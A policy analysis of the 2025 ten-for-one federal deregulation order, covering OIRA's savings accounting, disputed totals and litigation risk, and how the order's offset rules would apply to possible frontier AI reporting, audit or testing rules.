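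That rule, from the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, exempted American companies from reporting who owns them. Congress had created the requirement to make shell companies harder to use for money laundering, and the statute remains in force, so a later administration could restore the reporting. The $128.6 billion in the accounts is calculated as if the exemption will last forever, and is equivalent to about $9 billion a year at a 7 percent discount rate. If the savings are the same each year and a new president reverses the exemption after four years, their present value falls to about $30 billion.

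The laboratory rule would have applied medical device regulation to tests that laboratories design for their own use. A federal court in Texas threw the rule out in March 2025, and the Food and Drug Administration formally removed it in September. The $20.3 billion is a saving from that removal only if the rule would otherwise have survived, for example on appeal.

Outside estimates for the year are lower. American Action Forum's *2025* (2026) finds $129.7 billion in net savings from rules finalized in calendar 2025, mostly from two actions, and a 50.9-million-hour reduction in paperwork. The think tank counts only published rules with measurable economic effects, so it omits the change in airport screening. It still calls 2025 the most deregulatory calendar year in its records and believes the order "largely constrained new costs".

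OMB director Russ Vought said in the White House release that the administration had produced more savings in less than a year than in all four years of Trump's first term. The published totals support this, at $211.8 billion against roughly $190 billion. But agencies generally stated savings under the 2017 order in 2016 dollars, and prices rose by more than a quarter between 2016 and 2024. If the earlier total is in 2016 dollars, it comes to about $240 billion in 2024 dollars, which is more than the new total.

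The administration has a stronger case on new rulemaking. The Federal Register shrank from 107,262 pages in 2024 to 61,584 in 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, and the number of economically significant final rules fell from 129 to 43. Outgoing administrations typically hurry to finish their rules, which makes 2024 a poor comparison, so the Center also compares first years. The second Trump administration issued 43 economically significant rules in its first year, against 70 for Biden, 54 for Obama and 23 for Trump in 2017. Agencies thus issued about half as many of these rules in 2017, under the two-for-one order, as in 2025, under the ten-for-one order, although some of the 2025 rules are themselves repeals.

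Offset requirements explain at most part of this decline. Trump again froze pending rules on his first day in office, eleven days before he signed the 2025 order, and the Council of Economic Advisers estimates that the frozen proposals could have cost more than $180 billion. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) also describes cuts to the civil service and a wider effort to bring agencies under presidential control. Agencies still issued 2,441 rules in 2025, most too minor or routine to need offsets.

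Some regulation may also have shifted to informal methods. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors deregulation, reports in *The week in regulations* (2026) that formal regulatory activity in 2025 was at some of the lowest levels on record but that informal regulation increased. The order's broad definition of a regulation should in principle cover significant guidance, but it does little about pressure that agencies apply case by case or conditions they attach to a deal with one company.

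### Fiscal 2026: a lower ratio and a much larger total

By July 3, 2026, agencies had completed 752 more deregulatory actions since the fiscal year began on October 1 and planned another 702, according to Bloomberg's report on the July plan, carried by The Spokesman-Review. A White House official told Bloomberg that the government expected to meet the ten-for-one goal, but that a full accounting would have to wait until the fiscal year ended. OIRA released the previous year's accounts in December, so the fiscal 2026 accounts would be due around the end of 2026.

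In independent counts of published rules, the ratio of deregulatory to regulatory rules is well below ten to one. American Action Forum found 70 deregulatory and 11 regulatory rules between October 1 and July 2, a ratio of about 6.4 to one. CEI examined the 64 economically significant rules listed as complete in the July agenda and found 25 deregulatory, 12 regulatory and 27 that the order exempts or does not cover. CEI concludes that the administration can credibly claim to be offsetting its most expensive rules but has yet to demonstrate ten for one. Both counts omit the guidance withdrawals and small changes that also earn credit, so the official ratio will almost certainly be higher.

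Regulatory actions have become more common in the second year, as they did in 2018. Agencies issued five in eight months of fiscal 2025 and at least eleven in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. The fiscal 2026 actions have recorded costs of $45.7 billion. Some of the increase comes from laws passed by Congress. The American Action Forum counts 39 planned regulatory actions at the Treasury, up from 13 a year earlier. Many of the 39 would carry out the 2025 tax law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

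The costliest rule so far sets how much renewable fuel refiners and importers must blend into the US fuel supply, which the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to do. When the EPA issued it, the four regulatory rules of 2026 had a combined cost of about $41.6 billion, by American Action Forum's count. The budget is therefore not a general barrier to expensive regulation. It allows costly rules that Congress requires or the president supports, and the EPA had a very large saving to offset this one.

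That saving came from the repeal of the endangerment finding on greenhouse gases, which accounts for $1.09 trillion of the $1.11 trillion in net savings that American Action Forum records for the fiscal year through July 2. The other 108 rules in the tally account for net savings of about $18 billion, less than a tenth of what OIRA reported for fiscal 2025.

### Three totals that do not fit together

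In July 2026 the administration forecast a record year, and OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) projects $1.5 trillion in savings for fiscal 2026. In late October the EPA claimed that its own deregulatory actions had saved more than $1.6 trillion, according to WMAL's *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026). In mid-November the White House summarized Trump's first 21 months in *Trump Administration Delivers Record-Setting Results Through Executive Action* (2026). Bolden's *290 Orders In 21 Months* (2026) reports that the White House claimed in this summary to have cut more than 400 rules and saved $1.5 trillion.

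| Claim | Amount | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OIRA, December 2025 | $211.8 billion | All agencies, fiscal 2025 |
| OIRA, July 2026 | $1.5 trillion, projected | All agencies, fiscal 2026 |
| EPA, October 2026 | More than $1.6 trillion | One agency |
| White House, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | All agencies, since January 2025 |

The EPA claims more savings than the White House claims for the whole government. Both figures could be on the same basis only if the other agencies had added about $100 billion in net costs, but OIRA recorded that those agencies supplied all but about $0.5 billion of the $211.8 billion in savings for fiscal 2025.

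The two $1.5 trillion figures also conflict. If agencies had met the July projection for fiscal 2026, total savings since January 2025, including those from fiscal 2025, would be about $1.7 trillion. Either savings in fiscal 2026 fell about $200 billion short of the projection, or the White House reused the annual projection as a cumulative result.

The likeliest source of the confusion is the endangerment repeal, which has several official values. The EPA recorded $769 billion under the order's own accounting but publicly claimed $1.3 trillion, as American Action Forum noted when the agency announced the rule. The think tank also added up the savings and costs that agencies had estimated for large rules due by the end of September, and arrived at a further $236 billion in net savings, nearly all of it from a revision of fuel-economy standards. The fiscal-year total depends heavily on which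 value goes in:

$769 billion + $18 billion + $236 billion ≈ $1.0 trillion

$1,300 billion + $18 billion + $236 billion ≈ $1.55 trillion

The second sum is close to OIRA's projection, which suggests that the July figure used the EPA's public claim rather than the value the order's accounting method produces. OIRA did not publish a breakdown, so the match could be a coincidence. American Action Forum, using its own value of $1.09 trillion, reached $1.34 trillion. It thought agencies might still close the gap with rules that had no published estimate, or by assigning savings to actions outside normal rulemaking.

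Bolden reports the White House's figure for household savings as "about $17,500 a year for a family of four", but $17,500 is each family's share of the entire $1.5 trillion, not an annual saving. Dividing $1.5 trillion by $17,500 gives about 86 million, roughly the number of four-person families that the whole US population would make up. The Council of Economic Advisers used the same division in 2025, when it converted $907 billion into $10,600 per family "in present value terms". At the order's 7 percent rate, $17,500 is equivalent to about $1,200 a year, before subtracting anything the family loses from the repeals.

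The White House's count of 400 repeals does not match earlier reports either. OIRA reported 646 actions for fiscal 2025 and Bloomberg reported 752 by July, which add up to almost 1,400. The White House may have counted only formal rules and left out guidance.

A more demanding test would be whether agencies stay within cost allowances set in advance. OIRA said it was working with agencies on allowances for fiscal 2026, and that each would take account of regulations the law requires. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects agencies to find it harder to meet such allowances by removing obsolete text. But an allowance published after the fiscal year ends cannot influence what agencies did that year.

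### Repeals in court

The savings recorded from repealing a rule last only if the repeal does. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked legal challenges to the first Trump administration's deregulatory and other agency actions, and found that agencies lost, or backed down after being sued, in roughly four cases out of five. Earlier administrations had usually won a majority. Courts often objected that an agency had skipped a required step or had failed to explain why it was abandoning its earlier conclusions.

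One repeal from that period shows how unstable the results could be. In 2018 the Interior Department rescinded most of a 2016 rule that limited the waste of natural gas from wells on federal land. In July 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the rescission, partly because the department had not adequately justified its change of position. Three months later a federal judge in Wyoming struck down the 2016 rule itself. That ruling, rather than the repeal for which the department had taken credit, ended up freeing companies from the rule's requirements.

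The endangerment repeal is now the largest case of this kind. At least 24 states are suing over it, according to The Week. If the courts rule against the EPA, nearly all the savings that American Action Forum has recorded for fiscal 2026 would disappear. The outcome depends mainly on whether judges agree with the EPA that it lacked the legal authority to keep the standards. The savings themselves are also disputed. Peter Zalzal of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, told the BBC that drivers would spend about $1.4 trillion more on fuel.

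Agencies have also recorded repeals of rules that courts had already struck down. Besides the laboratory rule, CEI's inventory lists as deregulatory the withdrawal of a Federal Trade Commission ban on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a rival firm. A federal judge in Texas set that ban aside in August 2024, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. Dropping the appeal ended the chance that the rule would be reinstated, but the rule was already unenforceable when the ten-for-one order took effect.

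### Britain's longer experiment

Britain required departments to offset new regulatory costs to business for most of the 2010s. From 2011, they had to remove £1 of cost for each £1 they added. The government raised this to £2 in 2013 and £3 in 2016. The requirement applied to costs, not the number of rules, so departments gained nothing by splitting one repeal into several. An independent body, the Regulatory Policy Committee, checked the estimates before the government could count them. The American accounts have no such outside check, because OIRA both sets the method and publishes the results.

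The British government reported that it had cut the annual burden on business substantially by 2015, and then set a target of £10 billion in further savings over the next five years. In 2016 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that the government had excluded some of the most expensive measures from the target, including the National Living Wage, a higher minimum wage for workers aged 25 and over. The excluded measures were expected to cost about £8 billion, while departments had counted less than £1 billion in savings toward the target by then.

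Departments could therefore make progress toward the target while total costs to business rose. Verification helped little, because the committee checked the estimates for the measures that counted and could not add those that ministers had left out. Parliament abolished the target in 2023.

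## What frontier AI rules has the federal government considered, and does the order cover voluntary measures?

Federal agencies have never issued a frontier AI rule, so none has had to find offsets for one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, came closest on September 11, 2024, when it proposed requiring the largest AI developers to report to it every quarter. The Trump administration has left that proposal unfinished and has relied on voluntary arrangements for the safety of AI models. Some of those arrangements could also need offsets, depending on how agencies put them in writing.

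### The 2024 reporting proposal

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, and later that year it proposed making the reporting permanent.

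Under the terms in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to report if it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or planned to do so within six months. The same would apply to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster at that limit would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so the training would take longer.

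Each quarter the company would email BIS a list of its activities and plans, and BIS would send back questions for the company to answer within 30 days. The questions would cover how the company protected its training process from attack, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. BIS named weapons development, the discovery of software flaws and self-replication as subjects of interest. A company that stopped working at this scale would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had stopped.

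BIS expected its proposed rule to cover at most 15 companies at first and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The rule would not have required anyone to run a test or delay a release. The government still classified it as significant under Executive Order 12866, so a final version would need offsets under the 2025 order.

BIS based its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require reports from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS argued that military equipment would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know how reliable and secure they were.

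The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump took office. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, as Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Seeks Input from Public on National Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) notes. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the statute, so Commerce could have carried on. The administration's first list of planned regulations, the spring 2025 agenda, still included the rule and placed it at the final rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

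Commerce has since shown no interest in finishing the proposed reporting rule. Its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 lists rules on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones as the most important ones BIS plans. BIS does not appear to have published a final rule or a notice of withdrawal for the proposal. The policy database AGORA also lists it as unfinalized in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), though the entry relies on a copy of the document from November 2024.

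Under the 2025 order's accounting, Commerce has a small reason to withdraw the proposal formally. It could probably claim one deregulatory action, though no savings, if BIS published a withdrawal and took the rule off the agenda. Finishing the rule would instead require ten deregulatory actions to offset it. BIS seems not to have claimed the credit, perhaps because Commerce had no new regulatory actions to offset in fiscal 2025.

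### Binding rules on chips

BIS has continued to write binding AI regulations, but they cover hardware. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide framework for controlling exports of advanced AI chips. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined that announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The office concluded that the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect at that point.

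BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, in an interim final rule. The new rule also restricts remote access to advanced chips, so that buyers cannot evade export limits by renting computing power from data centers in third countries, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. Companies must file reports to be excluded from some of the license requirements.

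An earlier attempt at a chip rule failed in March 2026, when the administration withdrew a draft from White House review. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, cites a former official who thought the withdrawal reflected differing views inside the administration about AI dominance and national security. Commerce had promised to avoid anything like Biden's "burdensome" framework, but people who had seen the draft told Reuters it also seemed quite burdensome.

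None of these chip rules governs how developers test or safeguard their models. But the administration has been willing to impose binding requirements on the AI industry when the purpose is to keep American technology from foreign rivals.

### The turn to voluntary testing

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to worry the administration's national security officials. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. The White House drafted an order that would have given the government access to the most capable models for up to 90 days before developers shared them with other partners. It invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May.

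The ceremony was canceled. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) attributes this to an overnight pressure campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Trump said he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to the American lead over China. On June 2 he signed a revised order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which cut the 90 days to 30.

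Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the system, including a classified test of a model's hacking abilities and the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can choose to submit a model, and the NSA then decides whether it passes the threshold. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government select together. A law-firm analysis carried by Mondaq points out that the order has no criteria for choosing those partners.

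Participation is voluntary, and Trump's order expressly denies agencies authority under its framework to require licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Its test measures only hacking ability, whereas BIS's 2024 proposal would also have covered biological weapons and self-replication. Sacks expected the framework to apply only to models with a large step up in hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He called the shorter access period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases.

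Critics disagreed about how voluntary the framework would be. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "fiction" that would give officials more ways to control the industry. According to the analysis on Mondaq, which is closer to Thierer's view on this point, participation may be nearly compulsory in practice because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

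On September 29, 2026, the administration added another executive order and an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but no one can enforce it in court. It goes further in one respect than the June framework, which concerns individual models before release, because an auditor can examine how a company manages its models over time.

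### Congress and the calls for binding rules

The White House has said it wants Congress to settle national AI policy. In March 2026 it published a policy framework that asks legislators to protect children, ease permits for data centers and override state AI laws it considers burdensome. The framework would rely on existing agencies rather than create a new body to write AI rules. Tyler Thompson, a lawyer interviewed for TechTarget's *U.S. federal AI framework deemed aspirational, noncommittal*, estimated that 70 to 80 percent of it depended on Congress. He thought the odds of agreement were extremely low, mainly because of the plan to override state laws. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

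The bill closest to a frontier AI rule is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying them, with heavy daily fines for violations. Congress has not enacted it, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

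Narrower provisions have got further. According to CyberScoop, when Trump signed the June order, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called it a "rehash" of earlier proposals, citing Biden's 2023 order, bipartisan bills and the last three annual intelligence authorization bills that the Senate Intelligence Committee had passed. A committee vote does not make law, but it suggests that some members of both parties would support a federal role in testing.

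Some companies that a rule would bind have also asked for one. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three weeks later, it signed a voluntary accord. These positions are compatible because a company may want a rule that binds its competitors and accept a voluntary arrangement until one exists. A statute would also affect how the 2025 order applies, because the order gives way to legal requirements on some points.

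### Would a voluntary framework need offsets?

OIRA has not published a ruling on voluntary AI frameworks, so any answer is an inference from the text of the 2025 order and Clark's memorandum. The order binds agencies, not the president, so Trump needed no offsets to sign the June and September orders or the accord with the companies. Whether offsets are required becomes a question when an agency writes the documents that put them into practice.

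Suppose CISA published a guide that invited developers to submit their models, described the tests, and recommended safeguards. Under Question 2 of Clark's memorandum, the guide would need offsets if it was a final, significant guidance document that OIRA had reviewed and it imposed total costs above zero.

The guide could still count as guidance even if it were called voluntary. Clark included policy statements, bulletins and advisories in that category and told agencies to interpret it broadly. The opening section of the 2025 order, in the Federal Register, specifically criticizes guidance documents and policy statements that are not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act and add to "the risk of costs of non-compliance". A developer that joined a voluntary program to avoid official suspicion would be responding to much the same risk.

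CISA would have one good counterargument, that AI developers are not regulated parties on model safety and the guide is only an invitation. Clark took his definition of significant guidance from a 2019 executive order, which dealt with statements meant to influence regulated parties. AI developers face no federal safety regulation of their models.

If OIRA treated the guide as guidance, it would probably find the guide significant because it would raise novel policy issues. A framework that delayed major AI releases might also qualify as significant by harming a sector of the economy.

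The hardest question is whether an optional program imposes costs. A developer would spend staff time preparing a model for testing and might lose revenue while it waited. Under the usual baseline test, those are costs of the guide if the developer would not have borne them otherwise. But "imposes" suggests compulsion, and a developer that freely signs up presumably expects to gain more than it spends. The answer would depend on how much pressure the government applied, and Thierer and Sacks disagree about that.

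Government spending also counts as a cost, so it could bring the guide under the order even if OIRA disregarded what developers spent. If the guide required CISA to spend $7 million a year on testers and secure computers, that spending would have a present value of $100 million before any adjustment for the starting date. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, might then need ten deregulatory actions and $100 million in savings, even though the program was voluntary.

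The form of the document could change the result:

| Document | Would it need offsets? (inference) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's classified test of hacking ability | Probably not | Clark excludes guidance on military functions |
| A technical paper on how to measure model risks | Probably not | Clark excludes purely scientific research |
| An agency's testing agreement with one developer | Probably not | Clark covers agreements between agencies and does not mention contracts with companies |
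| A public guide to voluntary testing | Possibly | It depends on whether the guide imposes costs |
| Military procurement guidance that favors tested models | Possibly | Clark's exclusion for military guidance does not extend to procurement |
| Grant terms that require recipients to use tested models | Probably, if significant | New conditions on a grant may need offsets under Question 16 |

An agency could not avoid the requirement just by addressing the document to its own staff. Clark's exclusion for internal policies does not cover those that materially affect how the agency deals with outsiders. Instructions telling CISA employees which developers to investigate for refusing a test would probably not qualify for the exclusion.

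The Government Accountability Office concluded that Commerce's press release on the Diffusion Rule was a rule under the Congressional Review Act because of its practical effect. Clark's memorandum, however, excludes press materials from significant guidance, so a press release that added costs would probably need no offsets. His definition of a deregulatory action has no such exclusion, so an agency could seek credit for a press release that cuts costs.

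In practice OIRA would decide all of these questions. It could settle the matter by finding that a voluntary framework the president supports is not significant or imposes no costs. An agency that designed a framework without White House support would have much less reason to expect a generous interpretation.

### Did the budget prevent a binding rule?

The United States had no frontier AI rule even before the 2025 order. BIS did not finish its proposal in the three months between the end of the comment period and Trump's inauguration, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order eleven days before he signed the deregulation order.

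There is much more direct evidence that the administration opposes mandates. In January 2025 Trump ordered the removal of AI policies that he considered barriers to innovation. That September the White House science office asked the public, in a Federal Register notice, which federal rules were holding AI back. The June 2026 order credits American leadership in AI partly to the government's refusal to "stifle" it with burdensome regulation. When Trump cancelled the first signing ceremony, he cited competition with China. Accounts in Lennett, CyberScoop and Mondaq describe the dispute as a conflict between security officials and opponents of regulation, and none mentions offsets.

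The case for the budget is weaker because it depends on rules that officials may have chosen not to attempt. Having to take ten deregulatory actions could discourage an agency from starting even a modest reporting rule like the 2024 proposal. That would be very hard to prove, as in the Public Citizen case.

The budget also did not stop the November chip rule. A president who wanted a frontier AI rule could have the OMB director exempt it. The budget would matter more if an agency wanted a rule and the White House was indifferent, but there is no public evidence that any agency has been in that position on frontier AI since January 2025.

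## How large an offset would a frontier AI rule need, and who could supply it?

Any frontier AI rule that fell fully under the order would need ten deregulatory actions. The savings required could range from a few million dollars to tens of billions, as three hypothetical rules illustrate. Each rule starts in 2027 and lasts indefinitely, and the yearly costs, in 2024 dollars, are assumptions.

The first rule resembles the 2024 Commerce proposal and only requires developers to file reports, which costs $2 million a year. The second requires outside audits and stronger security for model weights, which cost $200 million a year. The third requires developers to hold back each new model while the government tests it. It costs $2 billion a year in lost surplus, the net gain that users and developers would have had from earlier access.

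For a permanent cost that starts in 2027, OIRA's method divides the yearly cost by 1.07³ and the result by 0.07.

| Rule | Assumed yearly cost | After dividing by 1.07³ | Present value, after dividing by 0.07 | Deregulatory actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | $2 million | $1.63 million | $23.3 million | 10 |
| Audits and security | $200 million | $163 million | $2.33 billion | 10 |
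| Release delays | $2 billion | $1.63 billion | $23.3 billion | 10 |

Together, the two steps multiply the yearly cost by about 11.7, so an agency that underestimated a rule's cost by $10 million a year would fall about $117 million short of the savings it needed.

### Are the assumed costs plausible?

The 2024 Commerce proposal in the Federal Register estimates that a reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each company if 15 had to report. The companies' costs would reach $2 million a year only if each hour cost $400. At $150 an hour, also an assumption, they would spend $750,000 a year, with a present value of about $9 million. The remaining $1.25 million of the $2 million could pay the officials who write the questions and read the answers, because the order's accounts include the government's own costs. The $2 million figure is therefore reasonable,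 if perhaps a little high. BIS considered the extra work too small to require a new cost estimate for its existing survey program.

The closest official estimates for audits and security come from cybersecurity rules. In its July 2026 list of pending rules, American Action Forum records $1.3 billion for a CISA rule that would make operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks, and $7.2 billion for a rule on incident reporting and information sharing by federal contractors. These are totals from the proposals, and agencies estimate costs over different periods, so they are not directly comparable with OIRA's permanent costs. If CISA's $1.3 billion covered ten years, it would average $130 million a year.

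The CISA figure could also change, because the rule was still unfinished on September 4, 2026, more than two years after CISA proposed it (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The agency held public meetings in June to collect more opinions on it.

Both cybersecurity rules cover far more organizations than a frontier AI rule would. Divided among 15 developers, $200 million a year is about $13 million each, enough to employ 33 specialists at $400,000 each, including overhead. That would be generous for audits alone, but it could be much too little if developers had to protect their models against foreign intelligence services, which might mean rebuilding data centers. A one-time cost of $1 billion counts the same as $70 million a year forever, so $200 million a year is equivalent to $1 billion of construction in 2027 plus $130 million every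 year. The $200 million estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

The cost of release delays is the most speculative of the three. Suppose each year's new models add $24 billion to the yearly value that people get from AI, and every model arrives 30 days late. Users and developers would lose 30/365 of $24 billion, or about $2 billion, every year. With a 90-day delay, the loss would be the same if each year's new models added only $8 billion. The loss would be close to zero if officials could test each model while its developer was still preparing the release.

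### Which agencies have enough savings?

A rule costs the same whichever agency issues it, but some agencies can offset that cost more easily than others. The table compares the likely candidates using OIRA's accounts for fiscal 2025. Unused actions are an agency's deregulatory actions minus ten for each of its regulatory actions.

| Agency | Net savings, fiscal 2025 | Unused deregulatory actions | Rules whose cost the savings would cover |
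|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | $0 | 9 | None |
| Homeland Security | $47.7 billion | 32 | All three |
| Treasury | $128.6 billion | 118 | All three |
| Energy | $2.33 billion | 15 | Reporting; audits and security |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | $0.42 billion | 0 | Reporting |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No actions | 0 | None |

Agencies have since issued more repeals and rules, so the balances have changed. The 2027 totals will also depend on the cost allowances the OMB director sets. But the table shows that the department with the most experience of frontier AI rules has almost no balance to offset a new one.

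Commerce, which proposed the 2024 reporting rule, has no recorded savings from its nine deregulatory actions. This may be partly because of the kind of rules it issues. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a Commerce agency that manages ocean fisheries, has 117 active entries in the July 2026 agenda. Many set catch limits or other recurring terms for particular fisheries, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Clark excluded routine annual limits from the budget, so they need no offsets and earn no credit.

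Commerce could still find savings in permits the same agency issues, which let companies disturb protected marine animals during other work, such as construction at sea. Because these permits allow something the law would otherwise prohibit, they resemble the enabling rules for which Clark lets agencies claim the full value of the newly permitted activity. Commerce would have to persuade OIRA that a permit was a one-time expansion and not a routine renewal, because OIRA generally compares a renewed program with its previous version and might not count its full value.

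Commerce could reach the required count of ten much more easily. It plans 64 deregulatory actions, by American Action Forum's tally, and was one short of ten at the end of fiscal 2025. Deleting one obsolete form with negligible costs would give it enough actions for any of the three rules, but it would still need the full $23 million, $2.33 billion or $23.3 billion in offsetting savings.

Typical deregulatory actions at other departments have saved little. The Department of Agriculture recorded 73 actions and $136 million in savings, an average of about $1.9 million each. Ten actions of that size would save less than $19 million, too little to offset even the reporting rule. Offsetting the audit rule would take about 1,250 such actions. The Department of Transportation's 78 actions saved $23 million altogether, about the cost of the reporting rule.

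Homeland Security, which includes CISA, has enough savings to offset any of the three. Much of its balance comes from letting airline passengers keep their shoes on, which saves each passenger roughly two minutes, according to Fox News (2025). The White House valued the time savings at $25.4 billion. Even if OIRA disallowed every other saving the department has claimed, including the disputed ones for chemical plants, the shoe policy would cover the $23.3 billion cost of release delays. Clark's guidance does not require savings to go to the people who bear the new costs, so time saved by travelers could offset costs to AI developers.

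Treasury has the largest balance of deregulatory actions but may need them for its own rules. The American Action Forum counts 39 regulatory actions that Treasury plans, which would require 390 deregulatory ones if all of them needed offsets. Treasury has 118 from fiscal 2025 and plans 83 more, for a total of 201. The shortfall may be smaller than 189, because OIRA may exempt some of the 39, and the agenda leaves out withdrawals of old tax guidance, which made up most of Treasury's deregulatory actions in the first year.

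Treasury's two rules on company ownership reports also show that actions can save very different amounts and still count equally as deregulatory actions. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* (2026) estimates that the 2025 interim rule removed 99.8 percent of the reporting burden and saved $84 billion. The White House claims $128.6 billion, probably in part because OIRA treats the savings as permanent. In 2026 Treasury replaced the interim rule with a final one, which saves roughly another $220,000 a year. Under Clark's method only that additional saving counts, and its present value is about $3 million.

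The Energy Department's savings almost exactly match the cost of the audit rule, so they would not cover a higher estimate. The department also has more than ten unused deregulatory actions and plans another 85. It would run the testing program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so its savings and unused actions could matter if Congress passed a similar bill and the resulting rules needed offsets.

The two commissions are in weaker positions. The FCC had enough cost savings to offset the reporting rule but had already used all its deregulatory actions. The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would have started with no savings or actions, although it has since withdrawn its ban on non-compete clauses.

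These differences could influence which agency regulates AI for reasons unrelated to expertise or legal authority. An administration that wanted to issue the audit rule quickly would find it easier through Homeland Security than through Commerce, even if Commerce had the stronger legal basis. The OMB director could remove part of the disadvantage by giving Commerce a positive cost allowance for the year. Agencies' plans inform the allowances, so Commerce would need to include the rule in its plan early. A larger allowance would cover the rule's cost, but Commerce would still need ten deregulatory actions.

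### Could Commerce borrow the savings?

Before sending its rule to OIRA, Commerce could ask the OMB director in writing to approve a transfer of savings from another agency. The amounts would be small for an agency with large savings. The audit rule would use 1.8 percent of Treasury's fiscal 2025 savings, and the release-delay rule about 18 percent.

It is unclear from Clark's memorandum whether an agency can transfer only part of the savings from a deregulatory action. Clark refers to transferring deregulatory actions "and associated cost savings", which suggests that the savings move with the action that produced them. Nearly all of Treasury's savings appear to come from one rule, so if Treasury had to transfer whole actions, it would have to give up almost its entire balance to lend Commerce $2.33 billion. But an agency can spend part of its own savings and bank the rest, so OMB could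 reasonably allow partial transfers too.

The EPA is the other obvious source of savings. It saved only $485 million in fiscal 2025 but recorded $769 billion in February 2026 for repealing its finding on greenhouse gases. The release-delay rule would use about 3 percent of that. But the repeal is still in court, and Clark says only that an agency should contact OIRA if a judge strikes down a deregulatory action, and that OIRA will consider each case separately. If the EPA lost in court after Commerce had used its savings, OIRA would have to decide whether Commerce, the EPA or neither must replace them.

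An agency that supplied the offset would gain nothing from the transfer and might object. But the OMB director only has to consult the agency, so a determined White House could presumably override its objections.

Commerce could also share the work with Homeland Security, either by issuing the rule jointly or by writing technical standards that Homeland Security then made mandatory. OIRA decides case by case how to divide the costs of joint rules, and of rules that take effect only when a second agency adopts them. Clark asks agencies to consult OIRA early about joint rules and to avoid counting the same costs twice. If OIRA agreed, a joint rule might let Commerce contribute its expertise while Homeland Security supplied the offsets. If Commerce wrote only the standards, they might still count under the order, because OIRA might find them significant in their own right.

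### What would change the score?

The same rule text can produce very different scores, depending on what companies already do, how long the rule lasts and what it replaces. The table applies several changes to the audit and security rule.

| Version of the rule | Yearly cost that counts | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| As first described | $200 million | $2.33 billion |
| Companies would do 60 percent of the work anyway | $80 million | $0.93 billion |
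| Rule expires after five years | $200 million for five years | $0.67 billion |
| Both of these | $80 million for five years | $0.27 billion |
| 60 percent of the work done anyway, and the rule ends state requirements costing $140 million | −$60 million | −$0.70 billion |

The first four versions would each need ten deregulatory actions. The last might itself count as a deregulatory action, though this is an untested inference from the guidance.

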